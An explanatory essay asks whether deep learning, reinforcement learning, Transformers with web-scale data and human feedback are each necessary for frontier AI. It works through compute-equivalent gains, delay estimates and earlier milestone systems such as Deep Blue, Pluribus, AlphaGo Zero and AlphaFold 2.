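# Which ingredients does frontier AI need? Deep learning, reinforcement learning, Transformers with web-scale data, and human feedback

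## What are the four ingredients, and what would make one of them necessary?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. In 2026 most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Explanations of how they became possible tend to name the same few inventions. Freethink's essay *There are no new ideas in AI* lists deep neural networks, Transformers and the language models built on them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reasoning. Another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives a longer history, from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought (writing out intermediate steps before answering) in 2024. Developers teach models to reason at length largely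 through reinforcement learning, so a slightly more general list is deep learning, reinforcement learning, the Transformer with web-scale data, and human feedback.

These ingredients worked, but whether any of them was necessary depends a good deal on what "necessary" means.

### The ingredients

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights to reduce an error. The simplest example has a single weight w that multiplies an input. If the input is 2, the right output is 6 and w starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w as −16, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8, which changes the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76.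 Repeating this step, a method called gradient descent, brings w close to 3. Training a large model applies the same method to billions or trillions of weights, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for each one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system with a reward that scores its actions, rather than with examples of the right output. Suppose a program must choose between two buttons, one of which gives a point 20% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If it presses the better button with probability p, its expected reward is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.6p, or 0.4 points when p is one half. The program isn't given those odds. It tries the buttons and becomes more likely to press a button each time that button gives a point, so p climbs towards 1. In longer tasks, the program maximises the expected sum of rewards over many steps, and the hard part is working out which of several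 hundred moves earned the points at the end. RL doesn't require deep learning, and a table of two numbers would be enough for the two buttons.

The Transformer and web-scale data are usually listed as one ingredient, but either can be used without the other. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label it, which is why the web could serve as a training set. The Transformer is the network that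 normally makes the predictions. Its layers use attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw directly on the others, whereas a recurrent network such as the LSTM processes the text step by step and keeps what it has read in a state of fixed size. A recurrent network can also be trained on the web, and a Transformer can be trained on a small collection of books.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a reward for tasks where nobody can write a rule to calculate it. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is commonly calculated as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the first and second answers. If the first scores 2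 and the second scores 1, that chance is 73%. The language model then trains by RL against these scores. Because RLHF includes RL, RL would be necessary for anything that required RLHF, but RL could be necessary even where human feedback was not.

Deep learning, the Transformer and web data enter the making of a chatbot in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but is awkward to talk to. It may follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, in RLHF it trains against the reward model, and in RL with verifiable rewards an automatic check, such as a unit test, provides the score. These later stages can take very little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly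 improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the post-training of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, at about 0.31% of the original training compute.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

On the strictest reading, an ingredient is necessary if no possible system could do without it, and hardly anything passes that test. A table that stored a good reply to every possible conversation of up to 100 tokens would need no neural network, reward or training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about 10^470 rows, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The table is therefore impossible to build in practice but not in principle, and most claims about the ingredients of AI are about what people can build with the resources they have.

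In a more useful sense, an ingredient is necessary if no system could do without it at the compute and data available. Whether an ingredient is necessary in this sense can change over time. A method that needs a hundred times the computing power of its rival may be infeasible for some task in one year and feasible but wasteful three years later.

An ingredient can also be necessary in the historical sense, meaning that progress would have come much later without it. This depends partly on what researchers would have tried instead and how soon somebody would have discovered the ingredient anyway. An ingredient may be necessary in the historical sense but not the practical one, or the reverse. For example, once one laboratory has trained a chatbot with human feedback, another can train a model to imitate that chatbot's answers without collecting any human comparisons of its own. The second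 model still depends indirectly on the feedback used to train the first.

A claim that an ingredient is necessary for "advanced AI" in general can't be tested in any of these senses. It has to name a capability, and preferably a score. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's fine-tuning improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, which makes it close to indispensable for that capability. They estimated that it was equivalent to more than a 130-fold increase on some other language benchmarks and had no benefit on many more. The level of performance matters as well as the task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an easy target makes a new algorithm look unimportant, because extra compute soon brings the old algorithm up to it. With a hard enough target, the new algorithm seems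 to explain almost the whole gain.

### Putting a price on a missing ingredient

Better methods and more computing power can often substitute for each other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. For language models, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

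A comparison of this sort needs some regular relation between compute and performance. The one that Ho and colleagues start from is a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters (the weights), D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is roughly 6ND. With a curve like this in hand, one can read off how much compute a method would need to reach a loss that nobody has yet paid for.

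Davidson and colleagues built their common currency, the compute-equivalent gain, on that possibility. It takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the same compute C and with the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the second result.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

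If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain was above 20, but only on those benchmarks. Twenty times more pretraining would also have improved the model at many tasks that a calculator doesn't help with.

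The idea is a little older than its name. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked what it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reverse the definition, which makes it more convenient for questions of necessity. They define the gain f so that the new method with compute C/f matches the old method with compute C. They also let f vary with C, written f(C). If f is the same at every scale, the two definitions give the same number. Otherwise, a gain is meaningful only for a stated amount of compute.

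Now the price can become a delay. Suppose the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year. With the new method, developers reach some capability at the moment when they can afford a run of size C. Without it they need fC, and they must wait d years until growth has supplied the extra factor. So g^d = f, and

d = ln f / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, an ingredient worth a factor of 30 in compute has a delay of ln 30 / ln 5 = 3.40/1.61, or about 2.1 years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly growth is 4 to 6, which gives a delay of between 1.9 and 2.5 years. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the factor, doubling the factor adds only five months.

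| Gain f | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if compute grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 30 | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 350 | 3.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 3,900 | 5.1 years | 9.0 years |

The table includes a slower column because the formula assumes that growth continues, and it may not. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but Epoch AI expects that the room to do so could run out within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Growth also depends on the method itself, since investors paid for fivefold growth partly because the models kept getting better. With a method thirty times less efficient, the money might have come more slowly, and g, which is used to calculate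 the delay, would then have been lower.

The other assumption is that f stays constant. If the old method instead needs kC^(1+δ) compute to match a new-method run of size C, the penalty grows with scale and the delay is (ln k + δ ln C)/ln g. Because C grows by a factor of g every year, the delay lengthens by δ years per year. With δ at 0.2, it grows by about ten weeks each year. In the worst case, the old method's performance levels off below the target. Gundlach and colleagues note that f is then undefined, since no amount of compute closes the gap, and the delay is infinite.

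FLOP are also an imperfect measure of cost. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that some designs succeed because their arithmetic runs well in parallel on modern hardware, which a count of operations doesn't capture.

For historical necessity, the formula leaves out rediscovery, which could shorten the delay. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a thought experiment in which nobody has discovered the Transformer by 2026. It argues that by then even an awful implementation might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it. The numbers are only illustrative, but it seems right that the more an ingredient matters at large scale, the harder it is to overlook once researchers reach that scale. The formula measures how long it takes to catch up by compute alone. The real delay ends when that happens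 or when somebody finds the ingredient or a replacement for it, whichever comes first.

### How the inference goes wrong

The most common argument that an ingredient is necessary is that every leading system has it, but this doesn't prove necessity. Every leading system has also trained on a lot of English text and on chips bought in bulk, and that doesn't show that AI needs either. Nor are leading systems independent of each other, because laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and start from recipes that already work. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes today's chatbots as close relatives on an evolutionary tree, with a recent common ancestor. If that's right, ten models that share a design are closer to one observation than to ten. A company about to spend a fortune on a training run also has every reason to choose the proven design, so the lack of a frontier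 model without a given ingredient may mean that nobody has tried to build one.

Ablations are better evidence, because they remove or revert one component and measure what is lost. But researchers mostly run them on small models, which cost less to train, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loose loss target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate 352 times for an early form of the Transformer. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay formula gives 1.3 years for a gain of 7.9 times and 3.6 years for 352 times. The 352 figure deserves some suspicion, since it extends the fitted curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their main analysis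 put the total efficiency gain since the LSTM at 3,360 times, but the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they varied the gap between the two curves' slopes by a quarter in either direction.

An ablation on a small model can also make an ingredient look essential when larger models don't need it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering the training data helps with small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

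Even at a single scale, removing parts one at a time tends to overstate each part's value. Gundlach and colleagues measured separate gains that, multiplied together, imply a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the loose target, but the measured figure was 7.9. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which would probably run worse than a Model T did because the rest of the car doesn't suit the engine.

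In an ablation, the replacement matters as much as the component removed. Engineers who lose a component use the next best thing and then spend years improving it. The Freethink essay argues that without Transformers the field might have settled on LSTMs or on state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks. It cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it roughly matched a Transformer on the same data. Their model was a counterpart of BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018, so the result proves little about the frontier, but it does show how much work a substitute may need before the comparison is fair. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, which they used as their baseline, and they concede that more extensive tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers.

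The gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT has the same weakness, because it combines the effects of two training steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on examples of people following instructions, then trained it against a reward model of human preferences. Crediting the whole gain to human feedback assumes that the cheaper substitute, imitating good examples, contributed nothing.

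## What do the milestones before large language models show?

Nearly all of the best-known AI systems before GPT-3, the 2020 large language model, did only one kind of task, such as playing chess or classifying photographs. Their builders combined the ingredients in very different ways. This variety is useful because a system that succeeded without an ingredient shows that its task didn't require it.

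The table covers thirteen systems. "Partly" means a system used an ingredient in a weak form or for a minor part of the job.

| System | What it did | Deep learning | RL | Transformer | Web-scale data | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | Played backgammon close to the level of the best humans | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov | No | No | No | No | No |
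| Watson (2011) | Beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| AlexNet (2012) | Won the ImageNet contest in classifying photographs | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| DQN (2015) | Learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
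| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Surpassed AlphaGo without human games | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Libratus (2017) | Beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Pluribus (2019) | Beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
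| AlphaStar (2019) | Reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicted the shapes of proteins, often with near-experimental accuracy | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

The tasks explain the last column. A game has a winner, a contest photograph has a correct label, and laboratories can measure the shape of a protein, so none of these developers had to ask people which of two answers they preferred.

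Some of the other entries are judgement calls. TD-Gammon's network had a single layer between its input and output. AlexNet was trained on photographs from the web, but only 1.2 million of them, each labelled by people. AlphaStar used a Transformer to process the list of units on the battlefield and passed the result to an LSTM.

### Chess and quiz shows, largely by hand

Deep Blue used none of the ingredients. Like most chess programs, it searched through possible moves and replies, scored the position at the end of each line, and worked backwards to find the move with the best outcome against good replies. It had 480 purpose-built chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). At that rate, it could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look about twelve moves ahead (six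 by each side) in every line, and further in lines where one player kept forcing the other's replies with checks or threats.

The score was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns that the chips could recognise, from a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. A rook, for example, scored more on a column with no pawns in its way. If the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open column. Campbell and colleagues describe this refinement as critical in the second game against Kasparov. The team chose and weighted most of the patterns by hand, and grandmasters prepared the openings. Learning had a very small role. An automated tool showed that the team had set the weights for the pawns sheltering the king too low, and there is some evidence that raising them improved play.

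Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to the new one 3.5–2.5. The team spent most of the time between the matches on the scoring function, which contained hand-built chess knowledge, but the engineers also more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480, and made each chip faster. The results therefore don't show how much the work on chess knowledge contributed. Even if only one thing had changed, six games per match would be too few to show that it caused the reversal.

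Watson's problem was much less well defined, since *Jeopardy!* clues contain puns and hints and can be about almost anything. The system searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, newswire and other texts, some from the web, and produced several hundred candidate answers. More than 50 scoring programs then checked the candidates in different ways. When one clue asked who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes. A statistical model fitted to old questions with known answers combined the scores into a confidence level for each candidate.

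Watson used reinforcement learning only for game strategy. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain how the team used it over millions of simulated games to train the component that evaluated the state of play when Watson chose a wager. Without it, Watson would have bet less well but known just as many answers. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that the machine "soundly defeated" its two human opponents in January 2011, after almost four years of work.

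In both cases, people supplied what a later system would have learned. According to Tesauro and colleagues, the work on Watson's question answering took two dozen researchers four years. Compute-equivalent gain is expressed in compute, not in this kind of human labor, which is harder to scale because the chess chips were useless for anything but chess and a new subject required new rules.

The method does not work for every board game either. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) points out that a chess player typically has 30 to 40 possible moves, while backgammon has several hundred continuations per turn, because each of the 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 legal moves. This made deep search infeasible on the supercomputers of the time, and after decades of work on hand-written scoring functions, backgammon programs were still much weaker than the best humans.

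Even in chess, a learned scoring function eventually did better. DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaGo, reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and lost 6. Learning was not necessary to beat the human champion, but it let AlphaZero outplay Stockfish with far less search, examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

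### Poker without a neural network

Poker is harder to search than chess because the opponents' cards are hidden. A player who bets only on strong hands reveals their strength by betting, so good play must include some randomness. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University and later developed Pluribus with Facebook. Both programs learned by playing against copies of themselves, without a neural network.

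Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a running total called regret for every action at every decision point. It measures how much better the program would have done by always taking that action than by following the strategies it actually used:

R_T(a) = Σ_{t=1..T} [v_t(a) − v_t]

Here v_t(a) is the value of action a in round t, and v_t is the average value under the program's mixture of actions in that round. The values are called "counterfactual" because they are weighted as if the program had steered towards that decision. In the next round, the program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and gives zero probability to any action whose regret is negative.

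Suppose the program starts by folding, calling and raising equally often, and the three actions are worth 0, 60 and 90 chips. The average is 50, so the regrets are −50, 10 and 40. In the next round the program never folds, calls 20% of the time and raises 80%. Its simulated opponents adjust in the same way, which changes the values, and the process repeats. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all the rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. There is no such guarantee for six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

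Poker has far too many situations to store, so Pluribus's developers grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed a rough "blueprint" strategy for this smaller game. During play, Pluribus refined the blueprint by searching a few steps ahead, assuming each player might continue in any of four styles. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server without graphics processors, which would have cost about $150 to rent. Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands over 10,000 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so the margin was positive but imprecisely measured.

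Pluribus, which used no neural network, is a strong counterexample to the idea that difficult games need deep learning. It had no hardware advantage to make up for the missing network, but its designers did help it by deciding which hands and bets to treat as alike.

### Do game-playing systems need human games?

Several comparisons between game-playing programs come close to being experiments on the effect of training on records of human play. The earliest is between two programs by Tesauro at IBM. Neurogammon was a neural network trained on recorded expert games. TD-Gammon was a similar network, but it began with random weights and learned by playing against itself.

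TD-Gammon's learning rule compares successive predictions. If the network estimates a 55% chance of winning before a move and 60% at the next position, the rule nudges the earlier estimate upwards. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next prediction. In symbols, the change in the weights w at step t is

Δw = α(Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1..t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

where Y_t is the prediction at step t, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇_w Y_k is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the prediction made at step k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At 0 only the latest prediction changes, and at 1 the correction goes all the way back without fading. This is one answer to the problem of working out which of many moves earned the points.

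A network with 40 hidden units, given only the positions of the pieces, roughly matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself, even though Neurogammon's input included features that Tesauro had designed to capture expert concepts. When he gave the self-taught networks the same features, they greatly surpassed Neurogammon. TD-Gammon 2.1 later lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. By then the program also had far more training and a short search, so the comparison with Neurogammon is clearer evidence about the need for human games than the result against Robertie.

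Backgammon may suit this method unusually well. Tesauro notes that the dice force a learner to explore new positions, and that even random play eventually produces a winner. A rival hypothesis is that the success came mostly from the game and the self-play set-up, rather than from reinforcement learning or the neural network. Go has no dice, so it was a better test of whether self-play could work more widely.

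AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions on an online Go server. It then improved through RL by playing against versions of itself, and trained a second network to predict the winner. During a game, a tree search used both networks to decide which moves to examine. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started from random play and trained a single network to predict both the moves its search selected and the results of its games.

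After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The older version had trained for several months. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat a stronger AlphaGo called Master by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero's better network, and not just the absence of human data, contributed to the 100–0 result. DeepMind's tests found that two changes in the network's design each added about 600 Elo points (a 600-point lead predicts winning about 97% of games). Master is a fairer opponent because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, though it started from human games and kept some hand-written features. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate humans. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught version did, but the self-taught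 version was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Human records were therefore unnecessary for Go, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them. Replacing them took a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for every move, so at roughly 200 moves a game, the three-day run needed on the order of 1.5 trillion. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero also depended on a perfect simulator, which was available because a computer needs only the rules of Go to generate new experience. By contrast, Tesauro had warned in 1995 that a program for financial trading might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

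The evidence from video games is more mixed. OpenAI Five, an LSTM trained by self-play, learned Dota 2 without training on human games and beat the world champions 2–0. Training took ten months and about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developers also designed intermediate rewards by hand, scripted some minor decisions, and restricted the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

AlphaStar, by contrast, began by imitating 971,000 human games of StarCraft II. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players, and RL took it above 99.8%. When DeepMind removed the human data in smaller experiments, performance fell dramatically, probably because random play in StarCraft almost never produces a sensible long-term plan. This result limits how far the lesson of Go extends, though it doesn't prove that human games are indispensable in StarCraft, since a much larger training budget might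 have made up for their absence.

### What the deep network added in 2012

The ImageNet contest of 2012 gave every team the same photographs and scored their programs on the same test. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and counted as wrong if none of them was right. AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, was a network with 60 million parameters and eight layers of weights, trained on two graphics processors for about a week. The official results from ImageNet (2012) include the following:

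| Entry | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, extra training images | Deep network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, supplied images only | Deep network | 16.4% |
| ISI | Hand-designed image features, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford VGG | Hand-designed features, several classifiers | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Hand-designed features, linear classifiers | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | Hand-designed colour features, linear classifiers | 29.6% |

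On the same training images, the deep network, SuperVision, made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, ISI. The extra images lowered its error rate by only another 1.1 percentage points, so they can't explain the gap. ImageNet (2013) later found that SuperVision beat ISI on nearly all categories, so its lead didn't come from just a few of them. The three best conventional teams all used Fisher vectors, which summarise many small patches of an image as one long list of numbers, and finished within a percentage point of each other. They were probably approaching the limit of that method at the scale they could manage.

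The contest compared whole systems, so depth wasn't the only difference. AlexNet also used fast code for graphics processors and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. The winning team averaged several networks, but a single network's error of 18.2% was still well ahead of the competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, reports a similar error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest data. There is good evidence that deep learning was necessary for this accuracy with the methods and computers of 2012. We don't know what another decade of work on Fisher vectors would have achieved, because most researchers stopped working on them.

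DQN allows a tighter comparison because DeepMind replaced its deep network with a linear function and kept the same learning method. In the video game Breakout, the score fell from 317 to 3. However, the linear function received much the same raw pixels, and it would presumably have done better with well-designed features, just as the self-taught backgammon networks did better with them.

### A protein model without reinforcement learning

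AlphaFold 2 is the least game-like system of the thirteen. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the sequence. It first collects related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they may well touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other.

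The network keeps two tables, one for the related sequences and one for the relation between every pair of positions in the chain. It passes them through 48 blocks of layers, which use each table to update the other. Many of the layers use attention, and some work on triangles of positions. The triangle layers help the table of pairs respect geometric constraints, such as that A and C can't be far apart if both are close to B. A final module converts the tables into 3D coordinates. The whole process runs several times, with each pass starting from the previous result.

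DeepMind trained the network on experimentally measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on confident predictions from an earlier version of the network. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, the network's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

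RL was unnecessary because the archive contained correct answers. Gradient descent could directly reduce the distance between the predicted and measured shapes, whereas nobody can give a Go program the correct move for every position. The availability of correct answers therefore explains much of the RL column. AlexNet also had labels and did not use RL.

### The disputed entries

Regret minimisation fits a broad definition of reinforcement learning because it learns by trial, and the payoffs of simulated hands determine which actions become more frequent. Unlike the RL in DQN or AlphaGo, it also uses the rules of the game to evaluate actions that the program didn't take. Libratus and Pluribus succeeded without deep learning, and if regret minimisation doesn't count as RL, they succeeded without any of the listed ingredients. Either way, some milestones didn't need RL, because Deep Blue,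 AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 didn't use it.

The classification of AlphaFold 2 matters more. It qualifies as a Transformer if any network built mainly on attention does. But it also has triangle layers and a module for placing atoms, which a language model doesn't have, so "partly" seems fair. Changing this to "yes" would make AlphaFold 2 evidence that attention is useful well beyond text, and no longer even a partial example of success without a Transformer. Eleven of the thirteen systems would still have no Transformer. Whether AlphaFold 2 used web-scale data is also debatable, because its related sequences come from databases with billions of entries, which is web scale in quantity if not in content. Either way, it was trained without web text, RL or human preferences.

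TD-Gammon has a single hidden layer, so a strict definition of deep learning would move it to the "no" column. That would change even less, because four systems are already in that column.

### Who decides what counts as a milestone?

No system in the table has general ability, which limits the conclusion more than any disputed entry does. AlphaZero is a general method for board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three games. DQN also needed a new set of weights for each Atari game. Watson covered the widest range of subjects but could only give short answers to quiz clues. An ingredient that none of these tasks required could still be necessary for one system that writes, reasons and programs.

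The choice of milestones also favours some ingredients. Eleven of the thirteen systems played games. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, called computer games one of the most successful and visible areas of AI research, and visibility is a large part of how a result becomes a milestone. A match against a famous champion has a definite date and score. Games are also easy to simulate and have an unambiguous reward, which suits search and reinforcement learning (RL). A list of milestones in machine translation or speech recognition would contain much less RL. The SAT solvers that Ho and colleagues used to study algorithmic progress need no neural network, but they rarely appear on such lists because they get little public attention.

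The companies that built these systems often also chose the contest. IBM organised the Kasparov rematch and proposed Watson's appearance on *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind arranged the match with Lee Sedol. A laboratory picks a challenge it has some hope of winning with its existing methods, and failures attract far less attention. Three of the thirteen systems came from IBM and six from DeepMind, and some researchers worked on several of them. Those researchers' shared habits partly explain why deep learning and RL appear together so often after 2015.

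This selection barely weakens the counterexamples, because one real success is enough for a counterexample. But it makes the number of "yes" entries a poor measure of an ingredient's importance. If the field's public contests had been about translating legal contracts, the RL column might have been almost empty.

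## What have the leading language models had in common since GPT-3?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 only to predict the next token, without the rewards or human comparisons of answers used to train today's chatbots. It was a Transformer with 175 billion parameters. About 60% of its training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, between four and five times the training compute of OpenAI Five.

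Users could give GPT-3 a new task without retraining it. Given a few English words with their French equivalents, it would continue the list with another translation. OpenAI trained the same design at a range of sizes, and Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *The novelty exposed* that this made the effect of size visible. GPT-3 was as awkward to talk to as any base model. Still, a language model could lead the field in 2020 and attempt a wide range of tasks without RL or human feedback.

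OpenAI brought human feedback to leading models in 2022, first with InstructGPT and then with ChatGPT. Their training also included RL, but only as a light final stage. Large-scale RL on reasoning problems followed in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, which it made by applying RL to a base model it already had. Researchers had experimented with both methods before leading models adopted them.

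Developers changed almost everything else about their models as they added these ingredients, so this sequence can't be treated as a series of controlled experiments. DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model of 2026 on about 32 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as GPT-3. V4 Pro is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token: 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. If N is only those 49 billion, 6ND is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30 times GPT-3's compute. A comparison between the two models can't separate the effect of RL or human feedback from the effects of more text, more compute and six years of smaller improvements.

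### What developers disclose about current systems

In November 2026, the models that scored highest on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index did not have public weights. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and its index combines several benchmarks. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

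Some information about models like these comes from summaries of their training content, which the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 of them. It also lists 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one.

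None of the three leading models appears on those lists by name. The most closely related models with a summary include GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content*, 2026). The data column covers all stages of training because the summaries don't separate pretraining from the other stages.

| System | Architecture | Training text | RL | Human or AI feedback |
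|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Not in the summary | More than 10 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl, OpenAI's own web crawl, data from partners and synthetic text | Not in the summary; press reports indicate yes | Not in the summary |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Not in the summary | More than 10 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl, Anthropic's own web crawl, licensed data, physical texts and synthetic text | Yes | Preference data, source not specified |

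The summaries cover training content and, unsurprisingly, leave out the architecture. The T in GPT stands for Transformer, but a product name doesn't specify a model's design. Both models very probably use attention, but the usual claim that every leading system is a Transformer rests partly on assumption for proprietary systems.

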